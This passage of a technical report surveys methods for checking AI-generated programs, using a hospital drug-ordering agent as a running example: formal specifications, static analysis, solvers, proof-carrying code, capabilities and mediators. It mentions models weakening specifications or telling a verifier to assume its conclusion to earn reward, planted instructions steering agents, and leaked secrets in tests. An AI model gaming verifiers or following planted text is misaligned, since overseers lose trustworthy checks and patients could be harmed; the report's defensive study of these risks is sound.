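One requirement allowed manual override except under two special conditions, and only 17% of its translations were correct. A typical wrong formula meant "if neither condition holds, override is permitted", which doesn't forbid override when a condition does hold. The hospital would make the same mistake if it wrote "if the patient has no allergy to the drug, the program may order it" and expected this to prevent orders for allergic patients. Under another requirement, the person who started a call could talk and everyone else could only listen. Only 27% of its translations were correct, and the wrong ones often covered the speaker or the listeners but not both. Confusion about which person a rule applies to could also produce the faulty version of Rule 2.

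A model can also mistranslate a requirement that leaves timing unstated. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements. One incorrect formula required an output to change immediately when the system entered a new mode, which was not what the requirement meant.

### Checking a translation

A second language model may not reliably judge whether a translation is right. Rosa and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini review translations and compared 24 of its verdicts with their own. The verdicts matched in 13 cases, and the model accepted three of the seven translations that the researchers considered wrong.

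Another method is to turn the formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it. Bayat and colleagues do this with fixed grammatical templates, so the English follows the formula exactly. But the templates would turn the faulty Rule 2 into something like "no order happens until an allergy reading happens", and a busy pharmacist might well approve it.

Concrete examples are harder to misread. In *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes several formulas, and the system shows the user short traces that the formulas classify differently. Each time the user accepts or rejects a trace, the system discards the formulas that give the other answer. On five sets of safety-critical requirements, the method was 1.57 times as accurate as earlier methods and reduced checking work by a factor of up to 10.83. The hospital could show its pharmacist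 the second row of the table above and ask whether a program may read A's allergies and then order for B. The pharmacist could answer without knowing any logic. The method works only if one of the proposed formulas is correct.

### Missing rules and facts the software cannot observe

A specification can also fail even if every formula translates the written rules perfectly. A program that reads the patient's allergy record, finds drug D listed and orders D anyway satisfies all three of the hospital's rules, because Rule 2 requires the program to read the record but not to act on it. The program in the first section checked for the allergy only because the model happened to write that check. The rules also set no minimum time between doses, so a program could schedule three 150 mg doses for the same minute. Comparing the formulas with the hospital's written rules would not reveal either problem,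 because the written rules have the same gaps. Someone has to anticipate the hazard or learn about it from an incident.

Other rules depend on facts that the software cannot detect. The hospital wants to limit how much of the drug a patient takes, but the software records only what staff and programs have ordered. A patient who brought tablets from home could exceed 600 mg without any order breaking Rule 1. The software also cannot detect an allergy that nobody has recorded. Better logic cannot supply the missing information, so the hospital has to collect it, for example by having a nurse ask about other medicines and enter the answer, or accept that the rule covers only recorded orders.

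Even when the software can observe an event, someone has to connect it to the term in the formula. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports that some translation benchmarks skip this step, turning "go to the green room and then go to the blue room" into a formula without defining what counts as being in either room. In the hospital, if read(p) were true whenever a program called `read_allergies`, a call that returned an error message would satisfy Rule 2.

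### Revising rules from labelled traces

Some missing rules become apparent only after the agent has been running for a while. AutoSpec (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules written by experts and revises them using traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It builds rules from a library of predicates, which are yes-or-no tests of a single event, such as whether a command deletes files or whether its target is a temporary file. Each of the study's two libraries had between 16 and 24 predicates.

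AutoSpec first applies the current rules to all the traces and collects the false alarms and the unsafe runs that the rules missed. It then uses inductive logic programming, a method of learning logical rules from examples, to find the smallest combination of predicates that separates the missed unsafe runs from the false alarms. AutoSpec generates possible edits from this combination, which can add a condition or an exception to a rule, remove a condition, or add a new rule. It tries each edit on all the traces, keeps the best one if it improves the score, and repeats the process.

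In the paper's running example, the initial rule blocks every network call. This stops nine safe scripts that install software with a package manager, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a script that steals passwords by reaching the network in an unusual way. AutoSpec therefore adds a rule against reading credentials and contacting an outside computer.

Ma and colleagues tested the system on 191 traces of agents running code and 100 traces of simulated household robots. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only when rules catch most unsafe runs and raise few false alarms. For code, revising the experts' rules raised the score from 0.70 to 0.98, cut false alarms from 31 to two, and reduced missed unsafe runs from one to zero. For robots, the score rose from 0.49 to 0.93 and missed unsafe runs fell from 35 to three.

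The paper presents these as results on traces that AutoSpec had not used for learning. But the robot figures cover all 52 unsafe traces in the dataset, which would have left no unsafe traces to learn from. A separate experiment is a better guide because AutoSpec learned from 70% of the traces and was tested on the rest, scoring 0.96 for code and 0.84 for robots. The revised rules missed about 8% of the unsafe code runs and 11% of the unsafe robot runs. That is clearly better than the experts' robot rules, but a hospital could not rely on such rules alone to prevent overdoses.

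AutoSpec can only combine the predicates in its library, and it has no temporal operators of its own. To learn Rule 2, it would need a predicate such as "the program has already read this patient's allergy record". If the library contained only "the program has already read an allergy record", AutoSpec could never find the correct rule, however many traces people labelled. Ma and colleagues point out that the mistakes that remain when it finishes show where the library needs a new predicate. AutoSpec also depends on people recognizing which runs were unsafe. Because some of its edits loosen rules, a hospital should have someone approve each change before it takes effect.

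### Who should write the rules

The main argument for letting models draft specifications is that experts are scarce. Newcomb and Ochoa observe that many organizations skip formal analysis or limit it to the few requirements that justify the cost. A model can draft a formula in seconds, and an imperfect draft may be better than no rule at all. People do not reliably get formulas right either. Greenman and Saarinen studied how researchers and learners misunderstand linear temporal logic when reading and writing formulas.

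The argument for experts is that someone has to be able to recognize a wrong formula that looks right. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, at least one of a model's five attempts was correct for 87% to 93% of the requirements, but this helps only a user who can pick out the correct one. Experts also know things nobody has written down, such as how far apart doses should be, and the translation tests do not measure whether a model would notice that such a rule was missing. If the same model writes both the programs and the rules, it may make the same mistake in both, as with generated tests.

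For a short list of rules that protect patients, the hospital can do both. Doctors and pharmacists should decide what the rules are, a model can draft the formulas, and the staff can judge example traces before someone trained in logic approves the result. This process would be too slow if a model wrote a new specification for each request, so the specification would be another piece of generated text that nobody had reviewed. Rule 3 needs a new detail every time, which is the patient the request concerns. The hospital can keep the formula fixed and have the harness fill in the patient's number from the record the doctor has open.

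## Checking a generated program before it runs

Once the hospital has a specification, a tool can check each generated program against it before the program runs, using only the program's text. This is called static verification. A test of the faulty split-dose program would reveal the overdose only if the tester chose a patient who had already had more than 150 mg, but no more than 450 mg, of the drug that day. A static check covers every possible total, so it can reject the program before any order reaches the pharmacy.

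### Rice's theorem and restricted languages

No checker can do this perfectly for all programs. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. His proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish.

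No checker can correctly decide for every program whether it would break Rule 1, the hospital's 600 mg limit. If a line that orders 10,000 mg is added to the end of a program that orders no drugs, the new program breaks Rule 1 exactly when the original program finishes, because it reaches the added line only then. A perfect checker for Rule 1 could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

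A checker can still be useful if its designers give something up. Most designers accept false alarms, so the checker rejects some safe programs but never approves an unsafe one. They can also restrict the programming language. If programs can't loop or call themselves without limit, each has a finite number of paths, and a checker can follow them all. Or designers can require whoever wrote the program to supply a proof that it is safe.

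The Linux operating system has used a restricted language for years. Its eBPF feature lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the system, to filter network traffic or record events. A fault there could crash the whole machine, so a verifier checks each program first. It follows the paths through the code, tracks the range of values each variable can hold, and rejects any program that might read memory it shouldn't or run forever. At first it banned loops, but since 2019 it has allowed those it can show will end. Developers sometimes have to rewrite safe programs because the verifier can't show that they are safe.

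The kernel therefore already accepts code that no reviewer has seen, after an automatic check that usually takes a fraction of a second. But the verifier checks only that a program won't harm the kernel, so a network filter that passes can still block the wrong traffic. In 2020 and 2021, security researchers also used errors in the verifier's range tracking to take control of Linux machines.

The hospital could impose similar restrictions on the programs its agent writes, allowing only bounded loops and a fixed list of functions, with no way to run new code. A program could still read a record, add up doses and place an order.

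### Types and static analysis

Type checking takes the least effort of these methods and proves the least. A type specifies what kind of value a variable holds, so a type checker can reject a program that passes a patient's name where the dose should be. Types can also include units, which would let the checker reject a program that multiplies a weight in pounds by a dose per kilogram. But an ordinary type checker would accept a dose of 6,000 mg as readily as one of 60 mg, because both have the same type.

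Static analysis tools go further by tracking what values a program can produce. *Interval analysis* replaces each variable with a range. In the split-dose program, the check before the loop limits the day's total to at most 450 mg. Three orders of 150 mg could then bring it to 900 mg, so the tool reports a possible violation of the 600 mg limit. If the model changes the check to `total + 450 <= 600`, the total is at most 150 mg before the loop and at most 600 mg after it.

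Interval analysis calculates a range for each variable, which is quick but ignores how the variables are related. Suppose a program orders *x* mg of a drug in the morning and 600 − *x* mg in the evening. Each dose lies between 0 and 600 mg, so interval analysis gives a range of 0 to 1,200 mg for the total, although the total is always 600 mg.

Other tools analyze the order of steps. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks agents whose behavior developers have laid out as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval, and each edge is a permitted move from one step to the next. To find out whether a sensitive action always requires a person's approval, the tool deletes the approval nodes and searches the graph from the start. If it can still reach the action, some path avoids approval. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second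 on a graph of 5,000 nodes.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows of their own, some with deliberate defects. It found structural faults, such as dead ends, in five workflows and a missing human approval step in ten. These figures show that the tool can detect such faults, but they don't measure how common the faults are in practice. One of the example policies is meant to require approval for a software deployment, but its formula puts the approval after the deployment, the same mistake described in the previous section.

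Some agent frameworks allow a workflow to change while it is running, for instance by adding another agent. Xavier and colleagues warn that the guarantees may no longer hold, because the tool checked the graph as it was before the change. A new edge could lead straight to a sensitive action that previously required approval. The operator has to repeat the check after every change or prevent changes.

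### Committing to the program before reading

An agent that writes code one step at a time changes its workflow at every step, so no single check can cover the whole task. Writing the complete program first, as Piet and colleagues recommend for web agents, makes such a check possible. Text the program reads later can change the value of a variable or determine which existing branch the program takes, but it cannot add an action. A checker can therefore examine everything the program could do before an attacker can influence it. The software that runs the program must also disable functions that execute text as code, since these would let text add instructions after the check.

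Some programs still need a model while they run, for example to decide whether a note describes an allergic reaction. In the design that Piet and colleagues propose, this model has no access to tools and can only return a value of a declared type, such as yes or no. Planted text might still cause a wrong answer, so the checker can require the program to obey the rules whichever answer the model returns. That would keep the dose within the 600 mg limit, but the answer about the allergy could still be wrong.

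The check also relies on each tool working as described. Piet and colleagues point out that developers may have a model write these tools by inspecting live web pages, where an attacker could have planted instructions. A function that supposedly reads product reviews might then also send data to the attacker, as would every program that called it. They recommend that people write the tools by hand or validate generated ones before any agent uses them.

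### Solvers and the 600 mg limit

A *solver* is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. To check a rule, a tool translates the generated program into such conditions, adds the condition that the rule is broken, and runs the solver. Any solution is a specific case in which the program would break the rule. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the program obeys the rule for every input the conditions cover. The solver may also run out of time without an answer.

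Suppose a doctor asks for a daily dose of 5 mg per kilogram, for a patient who has had none of the drug that day. The model writes a program that accepts weights up to 150 kg:

```
weight = read_weight(patient)     # whole kilograms, 1 to 150
dose   = 5 * weight
order_drug(patient, drug="D", mg=dose)
```

The checker uses the solver to search for a whole number *w* from 1 to 150 for which 5 × *w* is more than 600. The solver finds 121 kg, which gives 605 mg. The harness returns this case to the model, which changes the second line to `dose = min(5 * weight, 600)`. The dose is now 5 × *w* mg up to 120 kg and 600 mg above that. The solver finds no violation, so the program obeys Rule 1 for every weight it accepts.

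The proof assumes that the patient has had none of the drug. If the checker also lets the amount already given vary, it finds new violations. For example, a 100 kg patient who has already had 200 mg would reach 700 mg. The program would then have to cap the dose at 600 mg minus the amount already given.

Another assumption is that `read_weight` returns kilograms. Suppose a patient weighs 60 kg (132 pounds) and someone has entered 132 in the record. The program calculates 660 mg, caps it at 600 mg and places the order, although the correct dose was 300 mg. The proof still holds, because Rule 1 forbids only totals above 600 mg. The cap even makes the mistake harder to catch, because without it the program would have tried to order 660 mg and a mediator enforcing Rule 1 would have refused. Types with units would help only if the record stored the unit along with the number.

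### An audit of 174 generated programs

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) combines static analysis, a solver and tests to audit programs for controlling a steel mill. A hot slab passes repeatedly between rollers, and before each pass the program sets the thickness to remove, the waiting time and the rolling speed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the programs in Python and improved them using feedback from a simulator.

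The audit has five layers:

- **Structure:** 29 checks look for problems such as forbidden imports and unguarded divisions.
- **Interval analysis:** nine checks include whether the three outputs stay within their permitted ranges.
- **Requirements:** a list of 11 rules states, for example, that the program must never make the slab thinner than its target. The last two layers enforce this list.
- **Solver:** in ten checks, the solver Z3 tries to prove requirements for all valid inputs.
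- **Tests:** 17 checks run the program on 207 inputs, partly to cover requirements that the solver can't handle.

The best-performing program passed 62 of the 65 checks and received warnings on the other three. Of the solver's ten checks, only three produced proofs; the other seven left their requirements to the tests but are counted as passes. The audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program, fast enough to run before every task.

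The three proofs covered the main safety requirements: the program never removes too much thickness for the target, never exceeds the mill's limit for one pass, and never requests a negative reduction. The solver proved all three for each of the 174 programs, but only by proving that every value on a list of permitted reductions was safe. Each program chose its reduction from this list using code that the solver's translator could not follow. The simulator enforces the list whatever the program requests, so the guarantee comes from the fixed software around the programs.

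Running the audit on so many programs also exposed errors in the audit tool. One requirement was that a thicker slab should never get a smaller reduction. When the translator met a line it couldn't translate, it kept the variable's old value, so in the translated version of the best program, the reduction was always zero. A constant reduction meets the requirement, so the solver reported the requirement as proved. The actual program requested a reduction of 2.0 mm for a slab 7.00 mm thick and only 0.7 mm for one 7.05 mm thick.

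The tool had "proved" this requirement for 63 programs in the same way. Siboni and colleagues corrected the translator to treat such values as unknown, and the solver then could not prove the requirement for any of the 174 programs. The tests found 13 programs that broke it but missed the violation in the best program. The tool had also "proved" another requirement for all 174 programs because it mistakenly compared a fixed formula with itself instead of examining the program. The corrected version proved that requirement for 98 programs.

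The best program also had a fault that none of the 11 requirements covered. In one simulated job, the slab reached 5.400015 mm on its way to 2 mm. The program could remove at most 3.4 mm in one pass, slightly less than the remaining 3.400015 mm, so it skipped its finishing step and requested a 0.5 mm pass. The simulator ignores passes below 1 mm, so the slab did not change, and the program repeated the request until the run ended. The program failed to finish five of 42 unusual jobs. Siboni and colleagues note that a one-line requirement to keep making progress would have caught the fault. The hospital's rules have the same gap, since a program that never orders anything satisfies all three.

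### Verified plans and verified policies

The steel programs were audited after a long search for good ones. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies a new plan during each task, which is closer to what the hospital needs. The model writes the plan in a restricted language. Each step contains at most one tool call, conditions determine which step comes next, and the plan cannot return to an earlier step. Soteria then translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that uses a solver.

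Dafny checks that every tool call meets the tool's stated conditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the operator's policies. For the policies, the translation adds an imaginary log that records each relevant call, its inputs and its result. An airline might require the agent to confirm that the customer has not yet flown before cancelling a reservation. Dafny then has to prove that every cancellation in the log follows a check for the same reservation. Rule 2 would work the same way, with an allergy reading for the same patient required before every order. If the proof fails, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to eight times.

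A model then carries out the task, using the plan as a guide. A runtime monitor also checks each tool call against the policies, because the model may depart from the plan and some plans never pass every check.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and office work. It committed no policy violations. The table gives the results for the 50 airline tasks, where success means completing the task without a violation.

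| Model | Success without safeguards | Success with Soteria | Cost per task without safeguards | Cost per task with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 60% | $0.031 | $0.125 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 62% | $0.020 | $0.134 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 70% | $0.076 | $0.132 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% | 88% | $0.318 | $0.796 |

Retail tasks cost between $0.13 and $0.64 each with Soteria. In both kinds of customer service, the agent made a new plan after each customer reply, which raised the cost. Office tasks needed only one plan each, and Soteria was cheaper on them than the unprotected agent with all four models because the plan prevented wasted steps. However, Soteria completed at most 19% of the office tasks.

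The monitor accounted for most of the reduction in violations. GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations on the airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash committed 27 when they used plans without verification or a monitor. Verifying the plans reduced these to 10 and 24, and adding the monitor and reusable verified sub-plans reduced both to zero. The zero is partly true by definition, because the monitor blocks violations of the same formulas the researchers used to count them. They corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results, so an operator with a new set of rules should expect some mistakes to get through at first.

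*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) verifies a lasting policy so that each task doesn't need a new proof. An operator describes a restriction in ordinary language, and a model turns it into a short Python function that allows or refuses an action, along with the conditions the function must satisfy. After clarifying ambiguities and testing the function, the system uses Nagini, a verifier for Python, to prove that the function meets the conditions. The agent must then submit each action to this function before carrying it out.

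On a benchmark of attacks against agents, 52% of attacks succeeded on average against an undefended agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. Asking a language model to judge each action also stopped every attack, but the agent completed 40% of its tasks, compared with 63% under VeriGuard. On a benchmark about which hospital staff may see which intensive-care data, a problem similar to Rule 3, VeriGuard made every decision correctly.

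It is hard to tell how much the proof contributed, because when Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time, the success rate of attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification. The proof also covers only the function, while a language model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's text. If that model extracts the wrong patient number, the function will correctly apply the rule, but to the wrong patient. The paper's main text gives no cost per task. The proof needs to be done only once, but every check needs a model call to extract the inputs.

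### Proof-carrying code

With a solver, the operator has to find the proof and trust both the solver and the translator. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed *proof-carrying code*, in which the program's producer finds the proof instead. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and a tool uses the policy and the program's text to derive a formula that is true only if the program is safe. The producer must supply a proof of the formula, and the recipient runs a small checker that confirms each step. If someone alters the program afterwards, the formula changes and the old proof will normally fail.

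For the capped dose, the formula to prove is min(5 × *w*, 600) ≤ 600 for every weight *w* from 1 to 150. The proof takes one step, because the smaller of two numbers is never greater than either. Other proofs take a long search to find, but checking each step against the rules of logic is still mechanical.

This suits language models because the recipient doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Aviation allows the same pattern, in which a qualified checker verifies the output of an unqualified tool. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) has a model write proofs about programs in Lean, a language whose small core checks every proof, so any proof that passes is valid, however strange the model's attempt. The system proved 62.3% of 77 tasks. In published results on the same tasks, Gemini 3 Flash scored 40.3% in Dafny and 7.8% in Lean.

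A model can still pass the checker by changing what it has to prove. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with rewards based on a verifier's reports. They had to guard against models weakening the specification, for example by excluding the difficult inputs, or inserting a statement telling the verifier to assume the conclusion. Their system therefore compares the submitted specification with the original and searches for such assumptions. The hospital would need the same precautions, and its harness, rather than the model, should supply the specification.

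With these precautions, recent models do well. Ma, Zhang and colleagues gave models specifications from DafnyBench, a collection of mostly textbook-sized programs, and asked for the code and the proof. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 97.6% of the time. Training improved their much smaller model from 66.1% to 93.5%, although they used the same test problems to choose the best version.

The researchers also tested the model on real software faults. For each fault, the model had to write a Python program that captured the required behavior, prove that program correct, and separately write a patch for the actual software. In the best results, 88.1% of the Python programs passed verification, while 72.5% of the patches passed the software project's own tests. The proofs did not cover the patches, which were separate code, so an operator should require a proof about the exact program that will run.

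### The cost of a proof for every task

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) gives the most useful figures on cost. Two models proved all 1,325 theorems about programs written in Rust, at a recorded cost of $643, or $0.48 per theorem. The cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, tried each theorem first and proved 1,146, and Claude Opus proved the rest. Some sessions left no usage record, so the true cost was somewhat higher. Harder theorems cost more, and ten of them averaged about $3.30 each.

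At $0.48 per task, the hospital's 10,000 daily tasks would cost about $4,800 a day, or $1.8 million a year. The price per task is 240 times the $0.002 list price of a sandbox for a one-off program, but a hospital might consider it reasonable for drug orders. The delay is a bigger problem, because the median proof took 32 minutes, including abandoned attempts, and a doctor can't wait that long for an evening dose. Using Opus alone reduced the median to three minutes but raised the price to $1.35 per task.

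Proofs can be much cheaper. *VERITAS* (2026) reports a cost of less than one cent per theorem attempted, whether or not the attempt succeeded, using inexpensive models on a set of 244. But these were general theorems, not statements about programs, and each took around three to five minutes. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a far more laborious ten-step process for verifying algorithms from the research literature, in which Claude Code writes the programs and proofs and people review the work. It succeeded on more than thirty algorithms, some of them difficult, but a hospital could not repeat it for every request.

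Reusing proofs would save time when requests resemble each other. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tests whether a proof still works after someone rewrites the program without changing what it does. To build the test, the researchers keep a rewritten program only if Lean can prove that it gives the same output as the original for every input. An operator could use the same kind of proof to show that a new dosing program is equivalent to one that has already passed. The new program would then obey the same rules about its output, and nobody would have to prove them again.

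The hospital's rules are also much simpler than most of these theorems. A short program with bounded loops, a few tool calls and basic arithmetic usually needs no model-written proof, because a solver can check it against the rules in seconds or less. Checking every program is therefore already practical for tasks of this kind. Proving that a program does everything the doctor wanted is harder, because someone would first have to write a new specification for each request.

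The operator also has to decide what to do when a program fails a check. If 2.4% of programs never passed, as with Opus on DafnyBench, the hospital would have 240 unverified programs a day. Soteria runs its best partly verified plan and relies on the monitor to block violations. For drug orders, it is safer to refuse to run the program and return the request to the doctor, who can enter the order by hand.

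## Limiting what a generated program is able to do

The hospital can also limit what a program is able to do without proving anything about its code. If a program can reach only one patient's record, nobody has to prove that its code doesn't read or change the others. The limit still applies if an attacker has influenced the program, and the same fixed software can enforce it on all 10,000 programs a day.

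### Sandboxes

The sandbox around each program already limits its access to the host computer's files and network, but sandboxes sometimes fail. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, point out that common sandboxes such as Docker and Firecracker have been audited but not proven secure. They cite Copy Fail, a flaw that remained in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade and let a program gain extra privileges.

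A sandbox also works at too low a level to enforce the hospital's rules. It can block network access, but the program needs some access to the drug-ordering system, and the sandbox cannot check whether an order is for the right patient.

### Capabilities and Rule 3

The first hospital program identifies the patient by a piece of text, "P-1042", and `read_allergies` accepts any patient's number because the harness connects to the database through an account that can open every record. The program therefore has far more authority than its task requires, and it complies with Rule 3 only if the model writes the right number.

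A *capability* is an unforgeable token without which a program cannot perform a given kind of operation. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described the idea in 1966. To apply it, the harness opens the record the doctor is working on and passes the program an object tied to that record:

```
def run(record):              # the harness supplies one patient's record
    allergies = record.read_allergies()
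    orders    = record.read_orders(drug="D", day="today")
    total     = sum(order.mg for order in orders)
    if "D" not in allergies and total + 200 <= 600:
        record.order_drug("D", mg=200)
```

No function takes a patient's number any more. Planted text might lead the model to try to open another patient's record, but the program would have no function that could open it. Rule 3 therefore holds without any check of the program's text. For a request about a whole ward, the harness would supply one capability per patient.

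Capabilities can enforce Rule 2 as well. If a successful call to `read_allergies` returned a token that `order_drug` required, no program could place an order before reading that patient's allergies.

All this works only if the program cannot forge a token or get around it. An ordinary Python program can inspect the objects it receives and might find the database connection inside one. The harness can prevent this by keeping the connection outside the sandbox, or the agent can write in a language whose compiler enforces the limits. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, using Scala. Each value's type records which capabilities the value can use, and the compiler rejects any program that uses a capability it does not have. The compiler also bans language features that could hide a capability from it.

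Capabilities can also expire. Suppose a program can access a folder only during one block of code, and tries to keep that access by returning a function that reads a file later. The function's type would include the folder's capability, so the compiler would reject code that returns it from the block. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which generated code fills a gap in a larger program and can use only the capabilities available at that point.

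Odersky and colleagues also put confidential data in a container. A program can apply a function to the contents only if the function has no capabilities, which means it can't send or save what it reads, and the result stays in a container. A hospital agent could use this to have a trusted local model summarize a patient's notes without exposing the notes or the summary to the cloud-hosted model that wrote the program.

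In a test of the container, two models worked on a software project that included a folder of secrets. In 131 trials per model, attempts to extract the secrets came from planted instructions or from the users themselves. When the container protected the secrets, none reached the agent's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The restrictions did little harm to task performance. On customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote Scala than when they made ordinary tool calls. On software repair, the one model tested scored less than two points lower.

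### L3M and its sealed programs

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon, written in Lean, that uses capabilities to control agents that write their own tools. A person gives the agent a *grant*, which lists what it may do, such as which web hosts it may contact. When the agent starts, the harness creates a token for each kind of authority in the grant. Every operation on files, the network or other outside systems requires a token, so code without the network token cannot express a web request.

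An agent that keeps repeating the same steps can write them once as a *sealed program*. The program's type lists the kinds of effects and data access it needs, so a person can see what it requests without reading the code. The paper's example counts the "to do" comments in a folder of source code and requests only permission to read files. L3M makes three checks before it offers the program to the agent as a tool:

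- **Seal:** The program must be a single expression that uses no unsafe features and assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. L3M checks the form of the expression before Lean processes it, because processing Lean source can itself run code.
- **Type:** The program can use only what it has declared. If it fetches a web page without declaring network access, Lean rejects it.
- **Authority:** The agent must already hold a token for everything the program declares.

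The program then runs with the agent's tokens, so it can do only what the agent could already do. It is saved as a tool that becomes available the next time the agent starts, but the checks are automatic, and a harness could also apply them to code that runs only once.

Lean has checked proofs of L3M's main guarantees, but each proof leaves something to other evidence.

| What Lean proves | What the proof leaves out |
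|---|---|
| A file path cannot lead outside the agent's folders. | The proof covers the path's text. L3M checks for links to other folders at run time. |
| L3M creates tokens only for authority in the grant. | A code checker prevents forged tokens, without a proof. |
| An agent cannot start another agent with more authority than its own. | A person can widen a grant later. |
| The parts of Lean that a sealed program names directly are all permitted ones. | L3M trusts Lean's processing of the source and the code that performs effects. |
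| L3M can restore a file the agent has edited. | Git, which stores the old version, must return what it saved. |
| By default, a reviewer sees every action that L3M can neither undo nor limit in advance. | The reviewer can be wrong, and a person can turn review off. |

Each theorem covers a single check, not a whole session. Eisenach and colleagues argue only informally that the checks together contain an agent. In particular, nobody has proved that a malicious Lean file cannot affect the computer while L3M loads it.

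L3M also keeps an append-only log for each agent, which only the harness can write. Its numbered, timestamped records include the initial prompt, messages, tool calls, results and changes to the grant. L3M records each action before starting it, so after a crash the log shows what was under way. The log may not show whether the action succeeded, because L3M records the result in a separate step. If a drug order appeared in the log without a result, someone would have to ask the pharmacy whether it had arrived. When a person rewinds an agent to an earlier point, L3M restores the files and adds a record of the rewind to the log without deleting earlier records, but it cannot take back a web request that has already been sent.

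### The cost of limits and reviews in L3M

Many agents ask the user for permission before a risky action, but Eisenach and colleagues cite a finding that users approve about 93% of such requests from Claude Code. L3M skips review for actions that it can undo or that a token has limited in advance. A second model reviews other actions, such as arbitrary shell commands, and the agent's reasons for them. This reviewer can suggest a safer alternative, and a person decides only if it and the agent still disagree after a short exchange.

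Eisenach and colleagues measured the cost on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Claude Opus 5 attempted each task three times in every configuration.

| Configuration | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell and no review | 41.7% |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% |
| L3M without a shell or sealed programs | 24.3% |

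They conclude that an agent without a shell can do about two thirds of what it can do with one. Counting successful attempts gives a less favorable result, 18 against 34, or just over half. The apparent benefit of sealed programs is one extra task out of 37. Eisenach and colleagues attribute L3M's gap to Claude Code mainly to a lack of tuning.

Reviewing a shell command took about 2.6 extra model calls and a median of 8.6 seconds, and review raised the total number of model calls by about 85%. About 90% of commands were judged safe, 6% led the agent to a safer tool, and 2.4% reached the point where a person would decide. Review made no clear difference to how many tasks the agent solved. The experiment measured only the overhead of review, so it does not show how often the reviewer would stop a harmful command.

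The limits hindered the agent much more here than in the customer-service tests with Scala. Those tasks came with a fixed list of tools, whereas command-line work often needs commands that nobody listed in advance. The hospital agent needs only a few operations, so strict limits should not hinder it much.

### Proving the mediator correct

A capability for one record does not limit the dose, so the hospital still needs its mediator to enforce Rule 1. The mediator has to judge correctly every order that any program might propose.

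Moon and Varshney describe a way to prove this. They represent the model in Dafny as a function with no body, so the verifier has to assume that it could return any action. For the hospital, let *t* be the day's total and *d* the proposed dose. The mediator accepts the order only if *d* > 0 and *t* + *d* ≤ 600, and then changes the total to *t* + *d*. The total starts at zero and no accepted order can take it above 600, so it stays within the limit whatever sequence of orders the program proposes. The condition *d* > 0 prevents a program from lowering the total with an order for −500 mg and then ordering a real overdose.

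Language models wrote the specification and proofs for a verified version of PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, and the Dafny verifier checked each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The verified version lets an agent read files only in its workspace, call only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. In one version, however, the specification restricted a list that was always empty, so Dafny accepted the rule even though it had no effect.

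The guarantee holds only if every effect goes through the mediator, and its strength depends on how narrow the permitted actions are. If one of them is "run this shell command", the proof establishes almost nothing about what the command may do.

### Comparing each effect with the request

Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, propose a mediator that checks whether an effect is the one somebody asked for. Their example is a device driver, which turns an operating system's requests into commands for hardware such as a disk. A model writes a new driver for each deployment, and they assume that the driver may be malicious. It can plan commands but has no access to the disk:

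1. **Observe:** The driver asks for the information it needs, such as which places in the disk's queue are free. The mediator supplies it with a single-use token tied to the request and to the current state.
2. **Propose:** The driver submits one command and the token.
3. **Validate:** The mediator rejects the proposal if the token has expired or the state has changed. It then compares the command with the original request, of which it has its own copy.
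4. **Commit:** If everything matches, the mediator sends the command to the disk and records the result.

Suppose the operating system requests a write to blocks 100 to 107, and the driver submits one that starts at block 200. Block 200 is a valid address and the data comes from the right part of memory, so a permission check would allow the write, even though it would destroy whatever was stored there. The mediator rejects it because the starting block doesn't match the request. The driver can choose only the place in the queue.

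The hospital has the same problem when a doctor asks for 200 mg and the program orders 400 mg. Rule 1 allows the order if the patient has had none of the drug that day, but a mediator with a copy of the request would refuse it. However, a doctor's request may not consist of exact values, as an operating system's does. The doctor may type "several smaller doses over the rest of the evening", which simple software cannot compare with an order. The doctor would therefore have to enter the drug and the total dose in a form, and the program could then choose the times.

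### Six conditions for mediation

Hu and colleagues list six conditions a system must meet before a mediator can check its effects in this way. This report adds the hospital examples.

| Condition | What it requires | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
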